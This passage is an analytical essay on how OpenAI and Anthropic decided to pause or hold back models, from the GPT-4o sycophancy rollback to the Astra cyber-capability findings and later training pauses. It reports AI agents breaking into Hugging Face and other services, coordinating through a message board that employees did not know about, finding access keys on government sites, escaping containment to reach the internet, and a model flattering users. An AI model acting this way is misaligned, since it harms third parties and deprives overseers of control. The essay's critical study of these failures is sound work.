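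Like the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had no figures showing that the update wasn't ready. OpenAI's figures were weak evidence, though, because people often like being flattered. The company had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so both the training and the trial favoured answers that pleased people. User approval was a misleading measure for OpenAI, much as the suppression of irregular heartbeats was for doctors in CAST.

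OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of flattery, and a premortem could have connected that discussion with the testers' impression that something was "slightly off". Someone who has to explain why the update failed must be more specific than that. They might write "it agreed with people who were making dangerous decisions", which is specific enough to test.

A simple, usable criterion could have been to withhold the update if it supported users' false beliefs or harmful plans more often than the current version did in 1,000 test conversations. Comparing the two versions would have avoided the need to decide how much flattery is acceptable. Building the test might have taken a few weeks, but ChatGPT's users would have lost little from the delay because they already had a version that worked.

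Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' opinions. In effect, this moved part of the burden of proof from the testers to the people who want to release the model.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could rule out

When Anthropic finished Claude Opus 4 a month later, its written criterion required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had to apply them if it could not show that a model was below this threshold.

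In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. After this and other tests, Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. It had been able to rule that out for every earlier model. Its policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a precaution.

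The criterion worked well here. It placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, so an unclear result led to more protection. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards before it needed them, so it could apply them at once and go ahead with the release, and it has disclosed no delay.

The security standard is harder to defend, because Anthropic had stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders only eight days before the release. By then it presumably had most of the test results and knew that Opus 4 might need ASL-3. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its security would have met the earlier requirement.

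A premortem on the release would almost certainly have produced a story about an employee copying the weights. Anthropic may have been right that few employees could steal a model, but changing the definition didn't address that risk. The company could have asked a trusted employee to try to take a harmless file of the same size and published the general result. If it still wanted the exception so close to the release, it could have kept the old standard and recorded a waiver, so outsiders would have known that Opus 4 did not meet, or might not have met, the original requirement.

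### Astra's path to release

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest example of a criterion set in advance that stopped work. The criterion was the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI based the conclusion on a few days of test results and on experts' opinions. On 7 August it also listed stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. A significant number of these tasks were still paused on 18 August.

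This was narrower than halting Astra's development, which the framework no longer required once OpenAI had specified its new controls. Still, OpenAI acted before it was sure and told the public within a day.

OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it has explained the pause in different ways. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By 1 September, OpenAI was writing that it had paused this training after the incident to harden its systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*,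 dates the halt to July, before anyone had reached a conclusion about Astra. The break-in was probably the main cause, and the finding about Astra may have prolonged some of the restrictions.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August after introducing new requirements for the systems in which it trains models. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had found two unknown flaws during a test and used them in an attack. It had also broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

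In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had announced 25 days earlier that the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyberattack abilities. The model was on sale by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that day that demand for the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

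OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a criterion that doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. In one published set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting Astra to accept at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the risk to the public is lower than this. But an outsider can't work out how much lower, and the company had not committed to a figure beforehand. If it had required, for example, that paid attackers fail to get a working attack past all the safeguards in a month, readers could have checked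 the result against that requirement.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack somebody without being asked. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. If Astra had 100 runs, the 3/*n* rule would put its attack rate below about 3% in that setting. The result is strong evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol there, but even 100 clean runs would be weak evidence that attacks are rare enough for a model with millions of users.

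A premortem might have helped more before the break-in than before the release. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Forlini reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference the company's agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services.

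OpenAI also tested afterwards whether the protections on its public products would have prevented the break-in, and believes they would have. The company already had these protections but did not use them during research. Suppose a premortem before those cybersecurity tests had started from the premise that a model had broken into another company during them. The team would have had to explain why nobody noticed. It might have written down that research models had weaker protections than the public ones, and a staged break-in could have confirmed this in a day or two.

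### The pause in September

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributes the pause to a research model gaining limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one incident, agents found access keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online. Condon reports that OpenAI announced the training pause a few hours after this disclosure. OpenAI later said that training had already stopped five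 days earlier, but readers that week would naturally have assumed that the incidents caused the pause.

No published criterion required OpenAI to stop all this training if a model reached the internet. OpenAI had explained a narrower rule, in place since August, under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they received a top-priority alert and could not show within 30 minutes that it was false. That rule may be why the first run stopped. Managers seem to have stopped the others in response to an incident, although OpenAI has not described how it made the decision.

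Before the incident, in August, OpenAI had said that it was separating its riskier work from the internet so that a single failure would not let a model out. It had also attacked its own research systems to look for weaknesses before resuming. If the September model was running under those controls, they failed within weeks, and the earlier tests had missed something. Paying an outside team to try to break out of the system before the restart would have been a better test, because people who design a barrier tend to try the routes they have already thought of.

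OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This restart criterion includes no measurement, threshold or test, and it relies on the confidence of the people who want to resume. The company could have written on the first day that training would restart once an outside team had spent a week trying to reach the internet and failed. A fixed condition also protects the company, because without one, critics can always argue that it restarted too soon.

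OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, three days before training resumed. They came too late for the incident that caused the pause, but they fill some of the gap for future pauses.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers were worried about the model, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

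OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was due to open the next day with a speech by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a launch date that close usually adds pressure to release. But politicians and journalists were also criticising the company that week, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump, which added pressure to hold back. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI stopped when its own staff objected. It may have had a precise "bar" in mind, but it didn't publish one, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a test or the managers changed their minds.

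### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, until January, though no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei explaining that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

This resembles a stop criterion, since the company set a standard, fell short of it and waited. But Anthropic chose the standard and the delay at about the same time, and the level of security that would be enough isn't stated in the passage. It delayed because its leaders judged that they weren't ready, which is not one of the two situations in which its policy commits it to a delay.

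Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This makes the delay more convincing, because if those employees had spent the six weeks improving the recipe for the next model, Anthropic could have made up much of the lost time once training began.

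Even so, the delay may have little effect on when dangerous models arrive, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime with the models it already has. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model of AI progress to estimate that a six-week delay would postpone their arrival by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

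The group expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, the 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research. If the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result supports Lifland's only weakly, because they used the same group's model.

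A short delay required for every new model can therefore slow progress more than a single longer pause. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has seen fully automated AI research, and small changes in assumptions can alter them a lot.

The number of days also doesn't fully measure what Anthropic gained, because a company that prevents the theft of its weights reduces the risk even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. The estimate matters more for his larger argument. As Gould and Bostock point out, he had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and two or three days is less than 1% of a year.

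It will become clear in January whether Anthropic has a standard for ending the delay. "At least six weeks" allows it to wait longer, but by then the computers will be ready and rivals will have moved on. The students in Liang's experiments found it hard to say that a product wasn't good enough when it just missed its minimum, and a team that has greatly improved its security may find it hard to say the same of its own work. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing now what must be true before training starts, such as an outside team failing to steal a dummy copy of the weights. Amodei makes a much larger promise of the same kind in his essay. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

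### What triggered the stops

These cases include six stops. A stop here means a withdrawal, a pause in work or a postponed start, and OpenAI's two pauses in the summer are counted separately.

| Stop | Trigger | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Incident | Users complained within days of release |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August 2026 | Prior criterion | It could not rule out the Critical level |
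| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run for longer, summer 2026 | Incident | It acted after the Hugging Face break-in, though it also cited Astra |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Incident | A research model had gained internet access |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Judgement | Its researchers were worried about unauthorised actions |
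| Anthropic delays its next model's training, November 2026 | Judgement | It wanted better security and alignment |

A criterion set in advance triggered one stop, incidents triggered three and judgement triggered two. If the finding about Astra was the main reason for the two-week pause, the count becomes two of each. Claude Opus 4 isn't in the table because its criterion led to stronger safeguards but no known delay.

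Six stops at two companies are too few to show how often criteria work, but they suggest why criteria triggered so few of them. The developers' capability thresholds cover what a model is able to do, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking well-protected systems. The three incidents arose from how a model behaved, by flattering users, attacking another company, or getting onto the internet when it should not have been able to. A company can have all three problems even if its models stay below every capability threshold.

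The invented company's second criterion, about attempted break-ins, covers this kind of conduct. A developer could adopt similar rules for its real models, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step in that direction. Such a rule still takes effect only after the model does something wrong, but a failed attempt can trigger it before anyone is harmed.

In both cases where a criterion took effect, the company strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The release isn't a failure in itself, since a capability threshold is usually meant to bring about better safeguards. But we have not yet seen either company keep a finished model off the market for long because a written criterion required it.

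The judgement calls also deserve some credit. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped at least once when no published rule required it and no recent accident with that model had embarrassed them. But OpenAI also made a judgement call on GPT-4o, with less public attention, and went ahead with the release. A company that can stop voluntarily does not necessarily need criteria less.

### What outsiders cannot see

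The table contains only stops that became public. If a model fails a test in March and the team fixes the model before the planned release in April, there is no delay to announce, and the company may never mention the test. The count therefore probably misses some of the best results of written criteria.

It misses bad decisions for the same reason. A company that saw a worrying result and went ahead has little reason to say so unless something goes wrong. Even when a stop reflects well on a company, the company may not be the first to report it. Beaumont notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the GPT-6.1 delay first. Companies also choose how to describe a stop, as the different explanations for OpenAI's summer pause show.

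If OpenAI had released Astra in early August with the safeguards it had then, the model might have caused serious damage or nothing might have happened, but nobody tested this. We can be more confident about GPT-4o because OpenAI released the update and saw the result, so the clearest evidence about these decisions comes from a mistake.

In November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

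Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but the models would still work on the companies' own systems, where the Hugging Face attack began. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a loss to itself. Six days before Amodei's essay appeared, the spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

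This report is hard to weigh. The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't worried. "Many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. But the sources know far more about the unreleased models than outsiders do, and two dozen is a lot of sources for a story of this kind. Their account also fits what the companies have disclosed about their own incidents.

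Some of them feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If so, these doubts either don't reach the people making the decisions or don't affect what they decide. A premortem would bring out doubts, but only among the few people who attend. Before each go/no-go point, the companies could also ask everyone who has worked with a model to estimate anonymously how likely it is to cause serious harm. Leaders would then know whether "many" means 5% of the staff or half, and could later compare the estimates with what the model did.
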